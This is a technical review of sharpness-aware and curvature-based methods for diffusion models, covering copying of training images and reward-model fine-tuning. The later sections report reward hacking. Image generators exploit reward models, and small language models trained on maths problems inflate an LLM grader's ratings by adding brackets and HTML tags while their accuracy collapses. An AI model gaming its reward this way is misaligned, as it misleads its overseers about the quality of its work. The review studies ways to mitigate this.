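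Diffusion models learn to generate good images before they start to copy their training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, identified separate timescales for the two. In experiments by Sule and colleagues, copying began later when the training set was larger. Their model soon memorised a training set of 128 CelebA faces, but with 10,240 faces it began copying only after about 100,000 training steps.

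*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) argues that researchers should now study what a model learns before it starts to memorise. Others have attributed the absence of copying to limited network capacity, the optimiser's implicit regularisation and the architecture, but Marion and Wu consider it unclear how these factors interact.

Counting copies at a single training step could therefore give a misleading picture of SAM's effect. If SAM only delayed memorisation by slowing the fit to the training data, stopping ordinary training earlier would do the same with less than half the compute. A useful trial would measure copying and image quality throughout training and compare models at equal quality.

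### Gradient norms and the generalisation gap

The size of the parameter gradient may also be related to generalisation. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, split the error of the learned score into three parts: the error on the training data, a term that depends only on the data and the noising process, and the generalisation gap of the denoising loss. They then applied an existing bound to this gap.

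The bound is for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise added to every update. A parameter $\beta$ controls this noise, with larger values meaning less of it. For a constant learning rate and no weight decay, the expected gap after training is, with probability at least $1-p$ and up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\sum_k \mathbb E\lVert g_k\rVert^2+\log\frac3p\right)^{1/2},$$

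where $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $\tau$ describes how much the loss varies between examples. Large gradients during training thus allow a larger gap. In tests on a mixture of nine Gaussians in four dimensions, the gradient term correlated well with the measured gap, especially when the added noise was small. It was also much larger than the gap, so the bound indicates the direction of the effect better than its size.

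Diffusion models normally train with Adam, which adds no such noise. For Adam, Dupuis and colleagues replaced $\beta$ with the batch size divided by the learning rate, a substitution they describe as a heuristic. The resulting quantity is the batch size $B$ times the average squared gradient norm, which they measured over the last 200 steps. It correlated very well with the gap for models trained on butterfly and flower images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation was strong for most training settings and seemed more reliable close to convergence.

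The same quantity appears in the theory of m-sharpness. With $V$ again the covariance of the single-example gradients,

$$B\,\mathbb E\lVert g_{\text{batch}}\rVert^2=B\lVert g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}(V).$$

Near convergence, this is mostly $\mathrm{Tr}(V)$, which GR penalises when it uses small groups of examples. In these experiments, models with larger gaps also had larger gradients, which is encouraging for GR.

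The result is still a correlation, because Dupuis and colleagues never penalised the gradient. They varied the learning rate and batch size, which can affect both the gradients and the gap. They also measured the gap in denoising loss, not the number of copies. Full memorisation produces a large gap. In the two-pixel example, the memorising function has a loss of 0.0013 on the training images and about 0.4 on new ones from a standard normal distribution. But a model could copy a few images often without much effect on its average loss.

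### How other training images erase a memory

*Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiments on parameter curvature and copying. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion: the network takes a mixture of image and noise and predicts the difference between the two. The main experiments used a transformer that generates CIFAR-10 images of a requested class.

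They planted target images in the training set and varied the other images of the same class. A generated image counted as a copy if its nearest training image was a target and the distance between them was below a threshold set using held-out images. The extraction rate is the share of targets that the model copied at least once. The table also gives conditional accuracy, which measures how well the generated images match the requested class.

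| Other images of the class | Training steps | Extraction rate | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, once each | 10,000 | 86.0% | 64.9% |
| 25, sixteen times each | 10,000 | 80.7% | 93.9% |
| 400, once each | 10,000 | 18.0% | 56.6% |
| 25, sixteen times each | 20,000 | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| 400, once each | 20,000 | 30.0% | 80.0% |

Replacing 25 repeated images with 400 distinct ones, while keeping the number of training examples the same, cut extraction from 80.7% to 18.0%. The model trained on distinct images was also much less accurate, so it may just have been undertrained. Longer training narrowed both differences but left a gap of 48 percentage points in extraction. The model trained on 25 unrepeated images was nearly as inaccurate as the one trained on 400, yet it had the highest extraction rate, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop in extraction.

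To find the mechanism, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same background images, meaning all the images other than the targets. Only one copy also trained on the targets. The difference between their parameters, $\Delta$, is the change that the targets caused. Continued training on the background can undo this change, and how strongly it does so depends on the difference between the background gradients at the two sets of parameters:

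$$\nabla L_B(\theta+\Delta)-\nabla L_B(\theta)=\int_0^1 H_B(\theta+s\Delta)\,\Delta\,ds.$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on the background images and $H_B$ is its Hessian. If the background loss has curvature $\kappa$ along $\Delta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $\Delta$ by $1-\eta\kappa$. With $\eta\kappa=0.001$, 37% of $\Delta$ remains after 1,000 steps, compared with 18% if the curvature is 70% higher.

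Higher curvature should therefore mean less copying, and the measurements matched this prediction. At a shared starting point, the curvature along the direction that best fits the targets was 0.038 for repeated images and 0.065 for distinct ones. At the end of training, 2.52% of the images generated with the repeated background were copies, compared with 0.44% for the distinct background.

As a causal test, they swapped the background's response between the two conditions. The model kept training on its own background, but the extra gradient caused by $\Delta$ came from the other background. The table shows the share of generated images that were copies when training on the targets stopped before the swap.

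| Training background | Source of the response | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated images | Repeated images (no swap) | 2.69% |
| Repeated images | Distinct images | 1.73% |
| Distinct images | Distinct images (no swap) | 0.52% |
| Distinct images | Repeated images | 1.62% |

The swap changed copying substantially in both directions. Random gradient changes of the same size had much smaller effects, giving copying rates of 2.41% and 0.64%. Conditional accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points, so the swap did not affect copying by making the model worse overall. With a U-Net and with another dataset, the effects were smaller but in similar directions. Moving the parameters along $\Delta$ without further training also raised copying, from 0.33% with none of the change to 3.71% with 1.5 times the full change.

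Yin and colleagues attribute about 90% of the swap's effect to the part of the response that lies along $\Delta$. This figure needs checking, because the eight published values behind it for each condition rise in exactly equal steps, for example from 2.475% to 2.895% in steps of 0.06 points. Independent training runs would not normally produce this pattern. The values behind the swap results in the table are irregular, as one would expect.

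The finding complicates a simple argument for SAM. If SAM also lowered the background curvature along $\Delta$, training on other images would erase a target more slowly, and the model might copy it more often. This doesn't contradict the result of Wu and colleagues, which concerns the largest curvature of the whole training loss at a memorising solution. Both effects could occur, and SAM's net effect on copying would depend on which was stronger.

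Overall curvature may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a separate analysis, Yin and colleagues predicted how much of what they learned from each target the models would retain. Adding overall curvature and update size to the predictors cut the average error only from 0.122 to 0.116. Adding the background's response to that particular target cut it further, to 0.095.

### Using input loss curvature to stop training

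Diffusion models can begin copying their training images while validation loss, the usual measure of overfitting, is still falling. Sule and colleagues found this in models trained on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images. The loss fell throughout training, yet most of the models eventually produced only copies. Stopping when the loss started to rise would therefore not have prevented the copying.

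They therefore tracked input loss curvature, which they define as the sum of the squared entries of $\nabla_x^2\ell(\theta;x)$. The average over the training images rose with copying, but it had already begun to rise before copying did. A better signal was the point at which the averages for training and validation images separated. On CelebA, this happened at about the step where copying began to accelerate. They propose to stop training when the relative difference

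$$\frac{\lvert C_{\text{train}}-C_{\text{val}}\rvert}{\lvert C_{\text{train}}\rvert}$$

exceeds a threshold, where $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{val}}$ are the two averages. For example, averages of 10 and 6 give a value of 0.4. This requires no generated images, whereas Sule and colleagues had to generate 10,000 samples to measure copying directly.

The paper doesn't establish a threshold that works across datasets, so this isn't yet a practical stopping rule. It also considers stopping when the difference peaks, but on ImageNet the peak came at around 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already memorising. The validation curvature reached its minimum and began to rise later still, which was also too late to stop training.

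The signal describes the model as a whole and doesn't identify the images most at risk. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature on average than the others. But once the CelebA model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how many copies of it appeared.

To study single images, Sule and colleagues asked how much the model's loss on an image changes if the image is left out of training. They bound this change by a constant plus a term that is approximately

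$$\tfrac32\,\kappa_i\,d_i^2,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the input loss curvature at the image for a model trained without it, and $d_i$ is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set. An image in a sparse, highly curved region can therefore have a large effect on the model. The constant may grow with the size of the training set, however, and could then be larger than the curvature term. Sule and colleagues themselves call the bound a plausibility argument.

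They tested it by removing the ten most memorised images and training again. The new model's curvature at those images roughly followed the difference in loss between the two models, but this relation did not hold late in training. The experiment changed the training data and only measured curvature. These results do not show that lowering input loss curvature would reduce copying, or that SAM would lower that curvature.

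### Sharp peaks in the learned density

A model that reproduces a training image concentrates probability tightly around it. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) measures this concentration with the Hessian of the log density, which is the derivative of the score with respect to the image. Large negative eigenvalues indicate a narrow peak.

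Computing all the eigenvalues is too expensive for a large model, but the length of the score gives an estimate of their sum. For a Gaussian with log-density Hessian $H_x$ and score $s$,

$$\mathbb E\lVert s(x)\rVert^2=-\mathrm{Tr}(H_x).$$

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance $v$, for instance, the score is $-(x-\text{mean})/v$, so its average square is $1/v$, and the curvature is $-1/v$. Text-to-image models produce one score with the prompt and another without it. An existing detector uses the length of the difference between these scores, because a memorised prompt steers generation strongly towards one image. Jeon and colleagues multiply this difference by the corresponding difference in Hessians, which gives more weight to sharply curved directions.

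They tested the detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, with 500 prompts known to trigger copies of training images and 500 others. After one sampling step with four starting noises per prompt, it caught 98.2% of the memorised prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The existing detector caught 94.4% under the same conditions. The sharp peak can therefore be detected before the image has taken shape.

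They also used this to avoid copies, by adjusting the starting noise until the density around it was less sharp. Let $s_\Delta(x)$ be the difference between the scores with and without the prompt. Their method, called SAIL, lowers

$$\lVert s_\Delta(x+\delta s_\Delta(x))-s_\Delta(x)\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ is a small step size and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the noise must stay plausible. The finite difference replaces a Hessian product, much as in F-GR, but here it moves the image and leaves the network's parameters alone. Compared with four methods that alter the prompt or how the model processes it, SAIL reduced similarity to the training images while keeping a better match to the prompt. The name includes "sharpness-aware", but the method has no direct connection to SAM.

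Jaziri and colleagues tracked the same curvature during sampling. They measured the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to the noisy image, which for an ideal model is the log-density Hessian times a negative constant. At intermediate noise levels, one direction became much more sensitive than all the others, and then the others became similarly sensitive. The effect was stronger on paths that ended in a copy. Afterwards, small disturbances were less likely to divert the path to a different image. The two-pixel example suggests why one direction might stand out. The memorising function is steepest halfway between the two training images, where a small change in the input determines which one it produces.

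Their training method, GeoReg, penalises sensitivity in this dominant direction. To save computation, they estimate it from a few random combinations of the network's outputs, and only for the most sensitive images in each batch. On CelebA, GeoReg cut copying from 8.8% to 1.6%, averaged over five runs. This is good evidence that reducing input sensitivity during training can reduce copying, because the researchers changed the sensitivity itself.

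Image quality may have suffered, since FID rose from 54.9 to 59.8. Jaziri and colleagues point out that removing copies can worsen FID even if the images look just as good. That is possible, but three other methods in their comparison reduced copying to 4.9–6.8% and improved FID to 49.0–52.2. On synthetic Gaussian data, where they could compare samples with the true distribution, GeoReg halved copying and covered more of the distribution than ordinary training.

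GeoReg is the closest of these methods to GR, but it penalises a derivative with respect to the image rather than the weights. By the first-layer inequality, SAM or GR might reduce copying in a similar way if the first-layer weights stay small. A simple first test would be to measure the input sensitivity of Lee and colleagues' SAM models and count how many training images they copy.

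## Sharpness-aware fine-tuning against a reward model

Developers often fine-tune a text-to-image model to raise its score from a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements to predict how much people will like an image for a given prompt. The reward can rise while the images get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. To counter this, Kim and Sim's *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* introduces RSA-FT, which uses SAM to flatten the learned reward instead of the denoising loss.

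### How reward training goes wrong

Let $x_0(x_T,c;\theta)$ be the image that the model produces from starting noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$, and let $R$ be the reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{c,x_T}\,R\big(x_0(x_T,c;\theta),c\big).$$

Both networks are differentiable, so software can pass the gradient from the reward to the image and back through the sampling steps. Doing this for every step takes a lot of computing resources, so the common methods take different shortcuts. DRaFT, as Kim and Sim use it, differentiates through only the last step, while AlignProp differentiates through a random number of final steps. ReFL jumps from a partly denoised image straight to an estimate of the clean one. DRTune makes the same kind of jump and differentiates through a tenth of the steps.

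In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with several rewards. A human-preference reward led to oversaturated colours, and an object detector led to simple scenes with little variety. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared with every reward.

The usual remedy for reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. *GARDO* (2025) argues that the starting model is flawed, so the penalty slows learning. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without the penalty show similar hacking once they reach comparable rewards, so the penalty mostly delayed the hacking in those runs.

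### Steep rewards as a warning sign

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image completely changes a classifier's answer. If a tiny change greatly raises the reward, the reward model is probably wrong there, because people would hardly notice the difference. They therefore define reward sharpness as the largest drop in reward within a small distance $\rho_x$ of a generated image:

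$$S=\mathbb E_x\Big[R(x)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho_x}R(x+\delta)\Big]\approx\rho_x\,\mathbb E_x\lVert\nabla_xR(x)\rVert.$$

The reward model doesn't change during training, so rising sharpness means that the generated images have moved to a steeper part of it.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the reward model HPSv2 and tracked two others, PickScore and ImageReward, as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. This fits their hypothesis, but the measurements come from successive stages of training, and any two quantities that drift during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

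### Perturbing the image and the parameters

RSA-FT uses two perturbations, each of which takes one step down the reward:

$$\hat\delta_x=-\rho_x\frac{\nabla_xR}{\lVert\nabla_xR\rVert},\qquad \hat\delta_\theta=-\rho_\theta\frac{\nabla_\theta R}{\lVert\nabla_\theta R\rVert}.$$

The second perturbation is SAM's with the sign reversed, because training now maximises its objective. Like SAM, the method treats both perturbations as constants when computing the update.

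To see what the first perturbation does, suppose an "image" is a single number $x$, and its reward is the larger of $1-|x|/10$, a broad hill, and $1.5-20\,|x-3|$, a narrow spike where the reward model is wrong. At $x=2.99$ the slope is $+20$, so ordinary training climbs the spike. With $\rho_x=0.1$, the perturbation moves $x$ to 2.89, where the spike has no effect and the slope is $-0.1$. Applying that gradient at 2.99 moves $x$ away from the spike and towards the top of the hill at zero. Training would still climb a false peak much wider than 0.1.

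The image perturbation can change the pixels in any way. The parameter perturbation changes the image by about $J\hat\delta_\theta$, where $J$ is the derivative of the image with respect to the parameters, so it tests the reward only against changes that the model can make. The combined algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate an image and compute its reward.
2. Pass the gradient back to the image to get $\hat\delta_x$, and on to the parameters to get $\hat\delta_\theta$.
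3. Generate the image again from the same noise with parameters $\theta+\hat\delta_\theta$, and add $\hat\delta_x$ to it.
4. Compute the gradient of the new image's reward with respect to the parameters, and use it to update $\theta$.

Kim and Sim used two H100 processors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four for the larger models, but they don't report training times. The steps of their method imply roughly twice the computation of ordinary reward training. The image perturbation alone should require much less. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so only the reward model has to run again, and one backward pass through the sampler is enough.

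### Results on four image models

Kim and Sim trained every model on HPSv2. The table shows the rewards with RSA-FT and, in brackets, the gain over the same method without it, recalculated from the rewards. The first eight rows use test prompts from the HPD dataset. The paper doesn't name the prompts for Flux.

| Model and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRaFT | 28.28 (+1.41) | 20.91 (+0.24) | 0.191 (+0.065) |
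| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | 32.02 (+7.09) | 21.53 (+1.32) | 0.528 (+0.496) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL | 35.81 (+0.86) | 22.13 (+0.17) | 0.932 (+0.138) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRTune | 35.57 (+0.64) | 21.92 (+0.01) | 0.903 (+0.061) |
| SDXL, ReFL | 32.66 (+1.45) | 23.08 (+0.42) | 1.111 (+0.072) |
| SDXL, DRTune | 33.74 (+1.38) | 22.94 (+0.16) | 1.208 (+0.113) |
| Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL | 31.43 (+0.21) | 22.41 (+0.04) | 1.168 (+0.017) |
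| Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune | 31.86 (+0.55) | 22.41 (+0.08) | 1.212 (+0.050) |
| Flux, ReFL | 30.32 (+0.16) | 22.64 (+0.07) | 0.932 (+0.019) |
| Flux, DRTune | 30.25 (+0.26) | 22.67 (+0.08) | 0.961 (+0.035) |

Some of the paper's printed gains are wrong. It lists the HPS gains for Stable Diffusion 3 as 1.45 and 1.38, which are the SDXL figures; the true gains are 0.21 and 0.55. For DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main results list an ImageReward of 1.452, but the text and the ablation give 0.903. The lower value is more plausible because the main results assign 0.903 to ReFL, which has 0.932 in the ablation. The table above uses the ablation's values for both methods.

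RSA-FT did better in every comparison, including on a second set of prompts, DrawBench. But the gains are small on the two newest models, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The large AlignProp gain is unusual because ordinary AlignProp only raised HPS from 23.57 to 24.93, while ReFL reached 34.95. RSA-FT may have fixed an optimisation problem with AlignProp as well as reward hacking.

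Ordinary reward training lowered PickScore below the original model's in only three of the ten cases: AlignProp, and both methods on Stable Diffusion 3. On Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33, and RSA-FT brought it back to 22.41. By this measure, most of the baselines showed little reward hacking for RSA-FT to prevent.

RSA-FT lowered the FID between images from the original and fine-tuned models from 76.4 to 48.7 with ReFL, but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune, so it doesn't simply keep the model near its starting point.

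### Which perturbation matters

An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 separates the two perturbations. These are the HPS values:

| Method | Neither | Image only | Parameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 27.30 | 27.83 | 28.28 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 30.98 | 31.56 | 32.02 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.67 | 35.77 | 35.81 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.09 | 34.81 | 35.57 |

DRTune is an exception to Kim and Sim's conclusion that each perturbation consistently improves every measure. The parameter perturbation alone lowered DRTune's HPS, and either perturbation alone lowered its PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. With AlignProp and ReFL, the image perturbation, which takes less compute, produced roughly 85% of the HPS gain from using both.

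Combining the parameter and image perturbations may not be the best choice for Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune. In the radius search, the parameter perturbation alone reached an HPS of 32.01 and a PickScore of 22.48, against 31.86 and 22.41 for the two together. The best radius was 0.01 for both perturbations. With an image radius of 0.1 or 0.001, HPS was slightly lower than with ordinary DRTune. Kim and Sim compared the radii on the HPD test set, which they also used for the main results, so the main results are slightly biased towards RSA-FT.

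### Judging one reward model with another

A fall in PickScore or ImageReward can reveal that a model is hacking HPS, but a rise doesn't rule it out, because the reward models may share blind spots. Hong and colleagues tested this with 202 pairs of images, one with visible artefacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. ImageReward reached 68%, counting ties as half. They didn't test PickScore, but it has much in common with HPS, since both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. The ImageReward gains are therefore more informative than the PickScore gains, though RSA-FT could raise all three rewards and still produce distorted hands.

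Human judgements avoid this problem. Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 trained with and without RSA-FT. Across the two models and two training methods, they preferred RSA-FT in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and in 57% to 68% for matching the prompt. Kim and Sim describe the study as too small for firm conclusions. It is also better evidence about image quality in general than about reward hacking, since the baselines on these two models showed little sign of hacking.

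A method can also appear to resist hacking just because it has optimised the reward less. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) controls for this by training every method until its aesthetic reward is close to 6.0 and then comparing the other measures. Kim and Sim didn't make this comparison, but RSA-FT reached a higher HPS than ordinary training in every row, so weaker optimisation doesn't explain its gains.

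Steep rewards may also not be the main cause of the artefacts. Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied flow models in *NormGuard*. These models build an image by adding up many small displacements, and reward training made the displacements 5% to 15% longer. Lengthening them all by a fraction $\delta$ raises the average squared size of the final image representation by about $2\delta$. The variation in brightness in the finished images rose by 24% to 46%, which appeared as harsh contrast and over-sharpened edges.

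Longer displacements had no consistent effect on the reward, so they could be a by-product of training rather than a way of exploiting the reward model. Penalising the extra length improved image quality, as judged by multimodal language models, and largely preserved the reward. However, Pan and colleagues used training methods that don't differentiate the reward, so their explanation may not apply to the methods Kim and Sim tested.

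### Gradient regularisation in language models

The clearest evidence that flatness can reduce reward hacking comes from work on text, where researchers can check the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) penalises the squared gradient norm of the expected reward and estimates the penalty's gradient with F-GR.

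Their argument is that similar outputs should deserve similar rewards, so a large difference between them is a sign of error. Suppose the true reward differs by at most $L\delta$ between outputs that are within a distance $\delta$ of each other. Let $P$ be the probability that two sampled outputs are that close but have learned rewards that differ by more than $K$, where $K>L\delta$. With $\sigma$ the logistic function, the reward model's loss at predicting preferences exceeds the best possible loss by at least

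$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P.$$

For $K=2$, $L\delta=0.1$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.025. To connect this to flatness in the parameters, the theory assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian randomness, which suits images better than text.

In one experiment, they trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Another language model, given the correct answer, rated each response, and this rating was the reward. Without regularisation, the ratings rose while accuracy collapsed, as the trained model learned to get higher ratings by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

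| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The results for the smaller model are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.8 points. GR also did best when the reward model was trained on preferences between responses. A model with 3 billion parameters beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with GR, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

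GR also increased the total time per step by only about 1%. It raised the time for a parameter update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, and Ackermann and colleagues reused them for the second gradient. RSA-FT can't save as much time this way, because its parameter perturbation requires a second run of the sampler.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that GR could make reward hacking worse if the reward is wrong in a flat region. They didn't see this in their experiments. However, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports exploitable plateaus in reward models that grade the steps of a language model's reasoning, so a flat reward isn't necessarily accurate.

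### Why this differs from pretraining

The denoising loss measures the error on real images. In reward training, the model generates its own images, and the main concern is that the reward model scores them incorrectly. A reward that changes sharply with tiny changes to an image is suspect, because such changes rarely affect people's opinions. No similar argument applies to the denoising loss, which can be steep in some parameter directions and still measure the error correctly.

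RSA-FT also perturbs the image, which ordinary SAM does not, and this perturbation accounts for a large share of the gain with some methods. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether a flatter denoising loss gives better images. Lee and colleagues test this more directly in their pretraining experiments.

### Fine-tuning on a few images

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, applied a sharpness-aware method to ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward model. They adapted SDXL to the style of just 23 icons. Their starting point was LoRA, which freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition $B_1A_1$, the product of two thin matrices. Bi-LoRA adds a second product as the perturbation:

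$$W=W_0+B_1A_1+B_2A_2.$$

At each step, one gradient computation updates both products. The update to the first lowers the loss, while the update to the second raises it, within a size limit. The second is discarded after training. The method doesn't need a second gradient because the perturbation builds up over earlier batches, much like the one in Momentum-SAM. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, a training step took 9% longer than with plain LoRA, compared with 115% longer when SAM was applied to LoRA.

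On SDXL, Bi-LoRA raised the CLIP similarity between images and their prompts from 32.4 to 33.1, and a text-to-text similarity from 42.3 to 46.8. If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, as they are elsewhere in the paper, both differences are less than 1.5 times their standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Neither measure shows whether the model copied any of the 23 training icons, which is a serious risk with so few images.
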